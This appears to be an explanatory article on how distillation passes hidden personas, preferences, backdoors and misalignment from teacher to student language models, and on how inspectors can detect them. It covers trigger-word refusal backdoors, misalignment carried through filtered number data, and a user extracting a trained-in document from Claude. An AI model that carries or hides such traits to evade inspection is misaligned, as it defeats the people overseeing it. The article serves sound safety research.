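# Hidden behaviours passed on by distillation, and how to inspect a model for them

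## What distillation is and what an inspector can examine

Knowledge distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a small, cheap model that does much of what a large one can do. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists two other uses: combining several specialist models into one, and teaching a model to do something without the extra instructions it first needed.

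A student model trained on a teacher's outputs can pick up a persona, a preference or a planted backdoor along with the skills the developer wanted, such as arithmetic or coding, and the people who trained it may not know. The disposition is then stored in the student's weights. An inspector who reads the prompt, the training data or a few hundred ordinary answers may find nothing wrong.

### The parts of a language model

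A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short strings such as a common word, a fragment of a rare one or a comma. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Google's Gemma 3 has about 262,000, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). At every position in a text the model computes one score per vocabulary entry, the logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token:

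$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07 at temperature 2. The model picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

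The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how text becomes logits. Training adjusts them in small steps to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from a target. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some stage of training. Loading one can go wrong unnoticed. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), a study of backdoors in distilled models, describes a discarded run in which the software did not recognise the names of the weights in a saved teacher and silently filled the missing weights with random numbers. An inspector should confirm that a checkpoint reloads exactly before concluding anything from it.

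Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added matrix, the adapter. The adapter is the product of two thin matrices, and their shared inner dimension, the rank, sets its size. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights has 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the block itself. Anyone who has both the base model and the adapter can switch the fine-tuning on and off, which makes it easy to compare the model before and after.

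Activations are the internal numbers a model computes as it turns an input into logits. Unlike the weights, they change from prompt to prompt. Researchers can record activations, and can also shift the model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to them, called a steering vector.

### What the student sees

In sequence distillation the student sees text the teacher has written and nothing else. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced it for machine translation. Their recipe was to train a teacher, have it write an output for every input in a dataset, and then train the student on those outputs in the ordinary way. The loss is the cross-entropy on the teacher's text:

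$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t})$$

In this formula $x$ is the prompt, $\hat y$ is the teacher's text, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the student gives to a token after everything before it. The loss falls when the student gives more probability to the token the teacher wrote. A single example doesn't directly show the student which other tokens had a high probability under the teacher, so it leaves out much of the information in the teacher's probabilities. Kim and Rush kept only one high-scoring translation per sentence, and for German and English they found that this translation held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability over all possible outputs.

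Logit distillation gives the student the probabilities themselves. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a student to match its teacher's distribution at a raised temperature. For a language model the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}} = T^2 \sum_t \sum_{a \in V} \tilde q(a \mid c_t)\,\log\frac{\tilde q(a \mid c_t)}{\tilde p_\theta(a \mid c_t)}$$

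where $V$ is the vocabulary, $c_t$ is all the text before position $t$, and $\tilde q$ and $\tilde p_\theta$ are the teacher's and student's distributions at temperature $T$. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows large when the student neglects tokens that the teacher favours. The factor $T^2$ is bookkeeping: softening shrinks the training signal by roughly that factor, and multiplying by it keeps the balance when developers add a second loss on the correct answers. *Inherited or Learned?* uses temperature 2 and a mixture weight of one half.

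Some papers, such as *Gemma 2* (2024), write the logit loss as a cross-entropy between teacher and student instead of a KL divergence. At temperature 1, the two losses differ only by the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which the student cannot change, so training is the same with either.

Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature because much of what a teacher has learned lies in very small probabilities. A digit-recognition model may give one handwritten 2 a chance of $10^{-6}$ of being a 3 and $10^{-9}$ of being a 7, and the reverse for another 2. In one test, they removed every 3 from the student's training set, and the student still misread only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. When they raised the student's built-in offset for the class "3", it misread only 14. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for pictures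 of other digits. So by 2015 there was good evidence that a student can learn about things its training examples never depict.

The same arithmetic applies to unwanted traits. If a teacher gives an odd word a 1% chance at some point in a text, the word will appear there in about one in a hundred samples, but its probability can be computed from the logits every time.

Few developers train the student on the full distribution, though, because storing hundreds of thousands of numbers per token takes a lot of space. The method in *Let the Data Decide* (2026) keeps only the teacher's $k$ largest logits at each position. Google trained its Gemma 3 students on 256 entries per token, sampled according to the teacher's probabilities, with the rest set to zero. "Logit distillation" in a model's documentation can therefore mean that the student learned from the teacher's outputs for a small part of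 the vocabulary or for all of it, and an inspector should ask which.

### How common the practice is

Distillation is now a routine stage in building open models. DeepSeek used plain sequence distillation when it fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples from its reasoning model R1 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). For the smaller Qwen3 models, the developers used the teacher's logits, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that this took a tenth of the GPU hours of the full four-stage training. Google distilled every Gemma 3 model during pre-training, and again afterwards from a large instruction-tuned teacher. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes both stages for Gemma 4 as similar to Gemma 3's.

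*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilling more than ten of them into a single student. This step replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage of the previous version. The distillation is on-policy, meaning that the student writes the answers and the teachers supply their probabilities at each position. The loss is a weighted sum over teachers, $\sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{E_i})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_{E_i}$ the $i$-th specialist. The student's distribution now comes first, so the loss penalises the student for favouring tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. DeepSeek computed the loss over the full vocabulary because estimates from single sampled tokens often made training unstable.

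This arrangement makes inspection harder. The student writes the text at that stage, so there are no teacher-written passages to check for suspicious content. DeepSeek's system also doesn't store the teachers' full logits, but rebuilds them from cached internal states when needed. A strange trait in the student has more than ten possible origins. Good records would help. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) advises developers to track versions of cached teacher scores and prompt templates. The advice is about training quality, but an inspector could use the same records to identify which teacher the student learned from and under what prompt.

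### Three senses of "hidden"

A behaviour can be hidden from the prompt, from the training data or from ordinary outputs, and each case calls for a different check.

A behaviour is hidden from the prompt when no instruction in the input states it. Context distillation produces such behaviours on purpose, by training a model to behave without a prompt as it or another model does with that prompt. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) used it in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* to build the effect of a medical system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's text) into models that then ran without the prompt. Someone who inspects the input to such a model will find only the user's question.

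A behaviour is hidden from the training data when nothing in the data mentions it. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher on questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, and had it write sequences of numbers. Training a small Qwen3 student on those numbers raised its test score from 50.0% to 56.3%. A control model, trained the same way but on numbers from a teacher that had not been trained on the test questions, scored 47.4%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because most of the study's conditions rest on a single training run and the advantage over the control was only 1.5 points on a harder test, GPQA. Still, someone reading the numbers would not have suspected that they had anything to do with a science test. The finding is closely related to subliminal learning, in which a student acquires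 a teacher's trait from data unrelated in meaning to that trait.

The remaining case is a behaviour that appears only under some condition. The standard example is a backdoor, where the condition is a particular input called the trigger. Mansurov and colleagues trained a Gemma teacher to refuse requests when a few everyday words, such as "name", "difference" and "many", appeared at random places in the prompt. It refused every request that contained the trigger and 2.5% of the same requests without it. An inspector who does not guess the trigger sees a normal model. A behaviour can also be hidden in more than one of these senses. A student inherited this backdoor through logit distillation without seeing any examples of it, so its training data looked clean, as did its everyday answers.

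### What an inspector may have

Inference-time inspection means running a finished model and examining its outputs, visible reasoning or activations. An inspector with black-box access can only query the model, while one with white-box access can also see its weights and activations. An interface may also return some logits along with the text, which gives a level of access between the two. The distillation literature uses "white-box" a little differently. Song and Zheng, for instance, use it to describe a student's access to its teacher's scores during training.

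| What the inspector has | What it allows | Inference-time inspection of the student? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Searching for text that states or demonstrates the behaviour | No |
| Teacher | Testing whether there was anything to inherit | No |
| Queries to the student | Reading its answers and visible reasoning on chosen prompts | Yes |
| The student's logits | Seeing which tokens it nearly wrote | Yes |
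| The student's activations | Looking for internal signs that the answers do not show | Yes |
| Base model | Measuring what the later training changed | No, this is comparison |
| Earlier checkpoints | Finding the stage at which a behaviour appeared | No, this is comparison |

Comparison also usually involves running models, but it differs in needing a second model, which the developer may not have kept or may not want to share.

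An inspector starts with the routes by which a behaviour could have entered the model, checking first whether someone trained a prompt into the weights, then whether unrelated data could have carried a trait, and then whether the student inherited a backdoor, which includes searching for the trigger. The inspector next screens the training data, where it still exists, and then examines the running model's answers and activations. How far a clean result can be trusted depends on how often such methods succeed on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw. Comparing the model with its base model and with control models can catch some of what the earlier checks miss. Measures to prevent transfer, including limits on who may have checkpoints, come after that.

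## Check whether a prompt was trained into the weights

A long prompt can give a model a persona or a set of rules, but the model has to process it again in every conversation, and it takes up space the conversation could use. Context distillation avoids both problems. The developer writes a prompt $c$ and has a teacher model answer many questions with $c$ placed before each one. The developer then trains a student, often a copy of the same model, on the questions and answers without $c$. After training, the developer can discard $c$.

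### How the prompt gets into the weights

The loss is the one used in logit distillation, except that teacher and student read different inputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctx}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_T(\cdot\mid c,x)}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is the teacher's answer, and $p_T$ and $p_\theta$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. Only the teacher is given the prompt $c$.

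Suppose $c$ describes a persona, and at some point in an answer only two words are possible. With $c$ the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and without it 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5}\approx 0.2355-0.1532\approx 0.082\text{ nats,}$$

a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Training raises the first word's logit and lowers the second's until they differ by $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$, at which point the divergence is zero. The student now favours the first word exactly as much as the prompted teacher did.

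The 0.082 nats is also the average evidence from one student sample for an inspector who knows both pairs of probabilities. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the persona takes $\ln 20\approx 3.0$ nats, or about 36 samples at that position. That is a small number, but a real inspector knows neither the position nor the persona.

### What developers have internalised, and at what cost

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wrote a 4,600-word prompt of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. They put it in front of ordinary training text and Stack Exchange questions, ran their largest model on the combined text, and stored the 50 highest log-probabilities at each token. Then they fine-tuned models of every size to match those log-probabilities without the prompt.

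Context distillation trains a model to respond as if a prompt were present, which is different from fine-tuning it on the prompt's text. For example, a model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. If it is fine-tuned on that list instead, it learns to count but not to begin its next text with 64.

The distilled models produced about as little toxic text as the prompted ones. Human raters preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence of a loss. The prompt contained no example of the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but models given it often avoided harmful behaviour. So even an inspector who has the prompt $c$ can't list everything it put into the weights just by reading it.

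Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, extended the method to task instructions. On ten tasks, their 11-billion-parameter model scored 9.0 on a measure of text overlap when given only the raw input, without instructions. After distillation it scored 34.7 on the same inputs, against 43.4 for the teacher with full instructions, and it read about one-eleventh as many tokens as the teacher. They also had the teacher reason step by step but trained the student on the final answers alone, so the student produces no working for an inspector to read.

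In another of their experiments, the student had to learn which numbered label stood for which task, then relearn the labels after they were shuffled. When each task's training inputs were all of one type, the student mostly ignored the label and relied on the type of input. It scored 68% with the right label and 61% with a wrong one. Mixing the inputs during training cut the score with a wrong label to 16%. A topic or format that the developer never meant as a cue can therefore trigger an internalised instruction, and an inspector who tests only general conversation may miss the instruction.

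Both of these methods train on text the student did not write. In On-Policy Context Distillation, the student instead writes its own answers without $c$, and a teacher given $c$ scores each token. Ye and colleagues reverse the divergence, as DeepSeek did when merging its specialists. Their medical prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on a test of medical questions from 68.4% to 72.2%. After 50 training steps, the model scored 76.7% without the prompt, compared with 75.2% for the older form of context distillation.

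A student that outperforms its own prompted teacher has probably learned more than the prompt. Ye and colleagues point out that, where gains in mathematics and games were similar, the student had also trained on questions the original model had not seen. Side effects were small, so general benchmarks would not have revealed the change. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that absorbed a safety prompt kept its score on the unrelated medical test, while the older method lowered it by about 4 points.

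A person doesn't need to have written or read $c$. In the same study, a model solved problems, wrote down lessons from its attempts, and then absorbed up to 16,384 tokens of these notes. In one version, the notes were drawn at random, with no check on their quality. One published note about a game of avoiding holes describes the holes as walls.

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) avoid a separate training run for each document. They trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, on about 3.2 million texts. It reads a new document once and produces a LoRA adapter that approximates the result of context distillation. On a 100-question sample from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, a small Gemma model with such an adapter reached 87% of the score it gets with the passage in its prompt. Producing the adapter took under a tenth of a second. Ordinary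 context distillation, with 100 practice questions per passage, took over ten minutes and reached 65%.

On longer documents, the adapter retained 86% of the score on one benchmark and about half on two others. It also hurt performance on unrelated tasks. When Charakorn and colleagues had the hypernetwork absorb only the sentence "You are a useful assistant", the model scored 0.096 on SQuAD questions asked without their passages, compared with 0.201 when the same sentence was in the prompt. Ordinary context distillation did not cause this drop. The speed matters most to an inspector, because a prompt turned into weights this way leaves no training set of its own to examine. The adapter starts out as a separate file, so the inspector should ask whether the developer merged any adapters into the model before release.

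### Characters and rules in commercial assistants

Researchers began training persona prompts into model weights early on. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) credits Choi and colleagues with doing this in 2022. Large laboratories now train whole documents about character and conduct into their assistants, though their published accounts omit much of the method.

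Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and said it uses the document at various stages of training. Claude uses it to write training data, including material that teaches the document, conversations where it might matter, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic doesn't call this context distillation, and this process goes further than the basic method because some of the data teaches the text as well as the behaviour. The company also says that some specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so an inspector shouldn't assume that a developer's public document covers all its models.

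OpenAI's method is closer to textbook context distillation. In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI announced that it teaches its o-series reasoning models the text of its safety specifications. According to the procedure quoted in thezvi's *On Deliberative Alignment*, OpenAI inserts the relevant specification into the system prompt, generates answers whose reasoning refers to it, removes the system prompt and fine-tunes on what remains. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) classes this as context distillation.

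*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a version in which the dataset leaves out the policies, but each example still contains the teacher's reasoning along with the question and the response. If that reasoning discusses the policies, an inspector can look for them in the training data, or in the finished model's visible reasoning when a request relates to one of them.

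In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built an open version of character training, which provides evidence that the laboratories' announcements don't. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of eleven personas, from loving to sarcastic to malicious. A teacher model answered questions with the statements in its system prompt, and a smaller student model answered without them. Training then pushed the student towards the teacher's answers and away from its own. The student then wrote 12,000 reflections and conversations in its new character and was trained on them. This last stage was meant to add detail that the original statements lacked, so here too the finished character can go beyond $c$.

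They then told the models in eight ways to drop any role and answer naturally. Models that had their persona from a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant, while the trained models mostly stayed in character. That difference could help an inspector who can't see a model's system prompt. A persona that disappears on request probably comes from the prompt, and one that persists more likely comes from the weights. This is an inference from their results, and steering vectors are an exception, because they also produced personas that held up well in two of the three models.

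Maiya and colleagues conclude that the training has little effect on general ability unless the persona calls for it. The malicious persona, whose instructions include misleading advice, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 67.4% to 53.9%. Their figures for the benign personas support the conclusion a little less well. The loving persona lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score on a test of truthfulness by about 7 points, and the same model gained about 10 points on a test of common-sense language understanding. Shifts like these may prompt an inspector to look harder, but the inspector can't tell from them what the persona is.

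### Getting the text back out of the model

The simplest step is to ask the developer for the teacher's prompt. If the developer didn't keep it or won't share it, only the model is left to inspect.

A model can sometimes describe what it absorbed. Maiya and colleagues asked a Llama model trained to be nonchalant for a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself. It listed "eight guiding principles", beginning with an easy-going nature, which restated the trained persona in new words. Because earlier research had found language models' self-reports unreliable, they measured character another way. They told each model to adopt one of two traits without naming its choice, then had another model guess the choice from the answer. Repeating this 25,000 times over about 150 traits produced a ranking of the traits the model tends to choose. An inspector could use this ranking without knowing the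 persona in advance, but would need one from before the training to see what changed.

The best-known recovery of a trained-in document came in 2025, when a user, Richard Weiss, tried to extract the system message of the newly released Claude Opus 4.5. He noticed that the model sometimes included a section called "soul_overview". *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025), a blog post, quotes his account. Weiss first suspected that the model had made the section up, because earlier Claude models had invented parts of their system messages. But when he regenerated the response ten times, the only difference was one dropped parenthesis. According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*, Weiss then had several instances of Claude reconstruct the text together. The reconstructed text was about 14,000 tokens long and covered Anthropic's mission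 and the model's values and nature.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic, first author of the 2021 paper, confirmed that the text was "based on a real document and we did train Claude on it", including during supervised learning. She said extracted versions were not always accurate but most were "pretty faithful". The constitution Anthropic published the following month is much longer than the text Weiss extracted. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts it at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the model's published system prompt. Anthropic was still revising the document in between, so the difference in length doesn't measure how much Weiss missed.

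Repetition was a good reason to investigate but not proof, because a model can also repeat a famous public text or a confident invention almost word for word. Weiss's reconstruction became solid evidence about training only when someone with access to the records confirmed it. An inspector who recovers a document this way should ask the developer about it.

The case may also make recovery look easier than it usually is, because Anthropic trained Claude on the document and later mentioned data made to teach the constitution's content. In plain context distillation, the student only has to predict the teacher's answers, not the words of $c$. An inspector should then expect at best a paraphrase, like the nonchalant model's principles, and perhaps nothing if the teacher's answers never described the persona. Training can pass on traits that the answers never mention, as when prompted teachers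 passed on preferences through lists of numbers. A model's failure to recite a prompt is therefore weak evidence that nobody trained one in.

### Putting the prompt back

An inspector who has a candidate for $c$ can add it to the student's input and see what changes. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran on-policy context distillation in 14 combinations of model and task, and in 9 of them restoring the original prompt lowered the student's score. If the student had fully absorbed the prompt, restoring it should have made no difference. They call the drop context-induced degradation, and explain that the training loss controls only how the student behaves without $c$, so its behaviour with $c$ can drift.

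They also propose a remedy, No-Context Anchoring, which penalises the student during training whenever its answers with $c$ differ from its answers without it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers or games won in six of their settings, first without the prompt and then with it.

| Model and task | Before distillation | After distillation | After distillation with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
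| Llama-3.2-3B, medical questions | 60.0 → 73.2 | 74.8 → 65.3 | 74.7 → 75.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety classification | 60.8 → 74.1 | 73.8 → 77.5 | 74.4 → 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical questions | 51.4 → 61.4 | 58.9 → 63.8 | 62.5 → 61.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, medical questions | 71.2 → 71.4 | 69.3 → 70.4 | 69.9 → 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B taught by itself, FrozenLake game | 65.6 → 75.8 | 63.8 → 52.6 | 69.5 → 65.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B taught by Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake game | 0.0 → 10.9 | 73.4 → 86.5 | 74.5 → 70.1 |

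The first row shows the pattern an inspector would hope to find. The prompt raised the Llama model's score by 13 points before distillation and lowered it by almost 10 afterwards. With the prompt, the student got 15.7% of the questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it. In the FrozenLake game, the model lost 41.2% of the games it had won without the prompt, but part of that figure must be chance, because the model sampled its moves at random and would not have won exactly the same games twice.

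Wang and colleagues did not test whether this effect can identify a distilled model, so its use as a check is an inference. A rule that treats any drop in score as a sign that the prompt was trained in would miss 5 of their 14 cases, and in 4 of the other 9 the score fell by only about a point or less. Anchoring removes most of the effect, and a developer might use it simply to improve quality. Charakorn and colleagues saw the opposite effect on two long-document benchmarks, where a model with a document already in its weights did slightly better when given the document again. Wang and colleagues also used only one training run per experiment.

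Judging by the reported figures, a better measure may be how much of the prompt's usual benefit has disappeared. In 12 of the 14 settings, the prompt helped the student less after distillation than before. The same was true in 12 settings with anchoring, which makes the prompt redundant instead of harmful. This measure requires the model from before distillation, and it can't work where the prompt never helped, as with Qwen3-8B on medical questions.

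A clear loss of benefit can also occur without a hidden prompt, because a model that has practised medical questions may have less to gain from a prompt about answering them. To tell the two cases apart, an inspector would need a control model trained on the same questions without $c$. The inspector should also try unrelated prompts of similar length, in case the student has become worse at reading any long prompt. With those comparisons, putting the prompt back could support a suspicion about a particular text, but it can't find the text. The inspector still has to get a candidate from the developer's files, the model's own descriptions or a guess.

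## Check whether unrelated data could have carried a trait

When a developer distils a medical prompt using medical questions, the answers show some of its effect, so a reader might guess the prompt. If the questions are unrelated to the prompt, the reader has little chance of guessing it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a system prompt to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls.

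Finding only numbers, code or arithmetic in a training set doesn't rule out a hidden trait in the student model. Whether the data could have carried one depends on the teacher and student models and on the training method, and researchers still disagree about some of the conditions.

### From owls to misalignment

Cloud and colleagues make a teacher from a copy of an initial model, using either a system prompt or fine-tuning. The teacher continues short number sequences, and a filter removes every completion that contains anything but numbers in the required format. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the initial model, the student, on the remaining completions without the system prompt, and ask it 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word." They compare the student with the initial model and with a control student trained on numbers the initial model generated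 without a system prompt.

With GPT-4.1, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. These figures come from Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the press release for the version of the study that *Nature* published in April 2026. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning about mathematics problems.

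Cloud and colleagues also tested a harmful trait and got the same result as with the harmless preference for owls. The teacher was misaligned, meaning it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, and the student became misaligned even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another version, the teacher wrote mathematical reasoning, and they kept only examples that reached the correct answer and contained nothing misaligned. That student also became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

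Fine-tuning on lists of numbers can pass on a teacher model's manner of speaking. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) gave one teacher a love of haiku and another a pirate persona, then fine-tuned a student of each on data containing only numbers. The haiku teacher's student answered a question about a river with a three-line poem. The pirate teacher's student described its typical day as plundering, drinking and map-reading.

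Cloud and colleagues found that the effect mostly failed when teacher and student had different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed on the trait to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a Qwen2.5 student, and most pairings of different GPT models also failed. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, which they think is probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The *Nature* paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, gives the condition as "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models". The failures are also evidence that the filter worked, because a different model should have been able to learn the trait if the numbers had encoded "owl" in some general way.

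### A theorem about one small step

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why the shared base matters. Teacher and student are networks with weights $\theta$ and output $f_\theta(x)$, and both start at $\theta_0$. The teacher takes a small gradient step $\varepsilon u$ on some loss $L_T$, where $u=-\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$. This could be the loss on texts that praise owls. The teacher's output on an input $x$ then changes by about $\varepsilon J_x u$, where $J_x$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights.

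The student then takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to match the teacher's outputs, on inputs of any kind. With a squared-error loss its weights move by

$$\Delta\approx\eta\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J_x^\top J_x\big]\,u,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u\cdot\Delta\approx\eta\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\|J_x u\|^2\;\ge\;0.$$

The last expression is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. One small step on any teacher output therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer unless the teacher's own step had no first-order effect on the teacher's outputs for those inputs. For token probabilities $p$ and a cross-entropy loss, the argument is the same with $J_x^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)J_x$ in place of $J_x^\top J_x$. Since $u$ points downhill on $L_T$, a positive $u\cdot\Delta$ also means the student has improved slightly on the owl texts, which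 it has never read. The proof doesn't hold if the two models start from different weights, because the gap between their outputs then reflects every difference between them, not just the teacher's last step.

The theorem does not guarantee that the student moves towards the teacher's trait. Suppose a model has two weights and its output is $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$. The teacher's weights have moved by $(3,1)$, and only the first weight affects its answer to the owl question. On the input $(1,-4)$ the teacher's output has changed by $3-4=-1$, so the student's step is proportional to $-1\times(1,-4)=(-1,4)$. The inner product of this step with $(3,1)$ is $-3+4=1$, which is positive, as the theorem requires. But the student's first weight has decreased while the teacher's increased, so the student's preference for owls is now slightly weaker.

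The theorem also covers only one training step, while real distillation takes hundreds or thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a teacher that has moved far from the shared start gives a clearer signal at first, but over a long training run the student may recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's change. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most developers use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately. That rescaling can make $u\cdot\Delta$ negative.

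Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to a teacher whose trait comes only from a system prompt. The teacher's weights are the same as the student's starting weights, so $u$ is zero. To apply the theorem to the owl experiment, one would have to find a change of weights that has the same effect as the prompt.

Even where the inner product is positive, it can be tiny. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a teacher whose trait was a known steering vector, so they could measure exactly how much of it the student recovered. The student's first gradient aligned poorly with that vector, but over many steps, a student trained on the teacher's full probabilities recovered it almost exactly from a few hundred examples. A student trained on sampled tokens fell well short even with tens of thousands. A small dataset is therefore much less reassuring after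 logit distillation than after sequence distillation.

### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier, where the mechanism is easier to see. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up in detail. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units and thirteen outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra ones with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights and trains only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

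This student is trained without any digits or labels, but it classifies more than half of the MNIST test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The loss doesn't involve its ten digit outputs, so the final weights leading to them stay at their random starting values. The improvement must all come from the hidden layers, which the digit outputs share with the three extra outputs. Training the student to match the teacher's extra outputs moved its hidden layers closer to the teacher's.

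Feng and colleagues then trained the student through LoRA, which limited how complex its weight changes could be. The student's accuracy rose with LoRA rank up to about 16 and then levelled off. When they restricted the teacher's update to a given rank, the student stopped improving near that rank. A trait that requires a complex weight change therefore seems to need a student with enough capacity to copy it, which matters for the LoRA dispute below.

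### How numbers could carry a preference

The earliest main explanation for language models is token entanglement, which Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025. A model computes each token's logit by comparing its final activation with a stored vector for that token. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so the vectors can't all be independent, and raising the logit of "owl" also raises the logits of some unrelated tokens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives "087" as an example. Under this explanation, an owl-loving teacher would write "087" slightly more often than usual, and training the student on "087" would raise its logit for "owl".

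*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) warns that a "link" between two tokens can mean several things. The tokens may rise and fall together in the model's outputs, they may have similar stored vectors, or the animal may be readable from an activation that plays no part in the answer. None of these shows that an activation controls the answer. Blank and colleagues report that subliminal learning still occurred after Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens from the training data.

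Schrodi and colleagues pointed instead to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions in a number list where a cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher would write different digits. Nief and colleagues report that leaving those positions out of the loss removed the effect. This locates the signal in the data, but it doesn't explain how learning those digits gives the student a preference for owls.

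Blank and colleagues offer an account of that step. They ran the initial model on number prompts with the trait prompt and with a neutral one, and took the average difference in activations as the teacher's direction. For the student's direction, they took the average difference in activations between the trained student and the initial model. As training went on, the student's direction aligned with the teacher's, while a control student's direction hardly did. They then tested whether each direction was necessary and sufficient for the trait by removing or adding it.

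| Intervention | Result with a prompted teacher | Result with a fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the teacher's direction while the teacher writes the numbers | Nearly all of the effect disappears | The student doesn't learn the trait |
| Add the teacher's direction to the initial model, with no trait prompt, while it writes the numbers | The student learns the trait | The student reaches 50% of the usual preference |
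| Replace the student's component along its direction with the initial model's, or remove it | Over half of the effect disappears | Over 80% of the preference disappears |
| Add the student's direction to the untrained initial model | The model shows the trait without training | The model reaches 58% of the usual preference |

This is better evidence than there is for the other two explanations, because Blank and colleagues changed the supposed cause and saw the behaviour change. On their account, a direction for "loves cats" has some effects with an obvious meaning, such as mentions of cats, and others specific to that model, such as a slight shift in its digits. The filter removes the obvious effects from the data, but the student can still fit the shifted digits by learning the direction, which also gives it the love of cats.

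An inspector could also use this account to predict which traits unrelated data can carry. Across 16 animals, those whose direction could change the initial model's stated favourite were mostly the ones that students learned to favour from numbers, with a correlation of 0.75. For four animals, including raccoons and giraffes, the direction had no effect, and no student learned to favour them. Students even learned random directions, but their behaviour did not visibly change.

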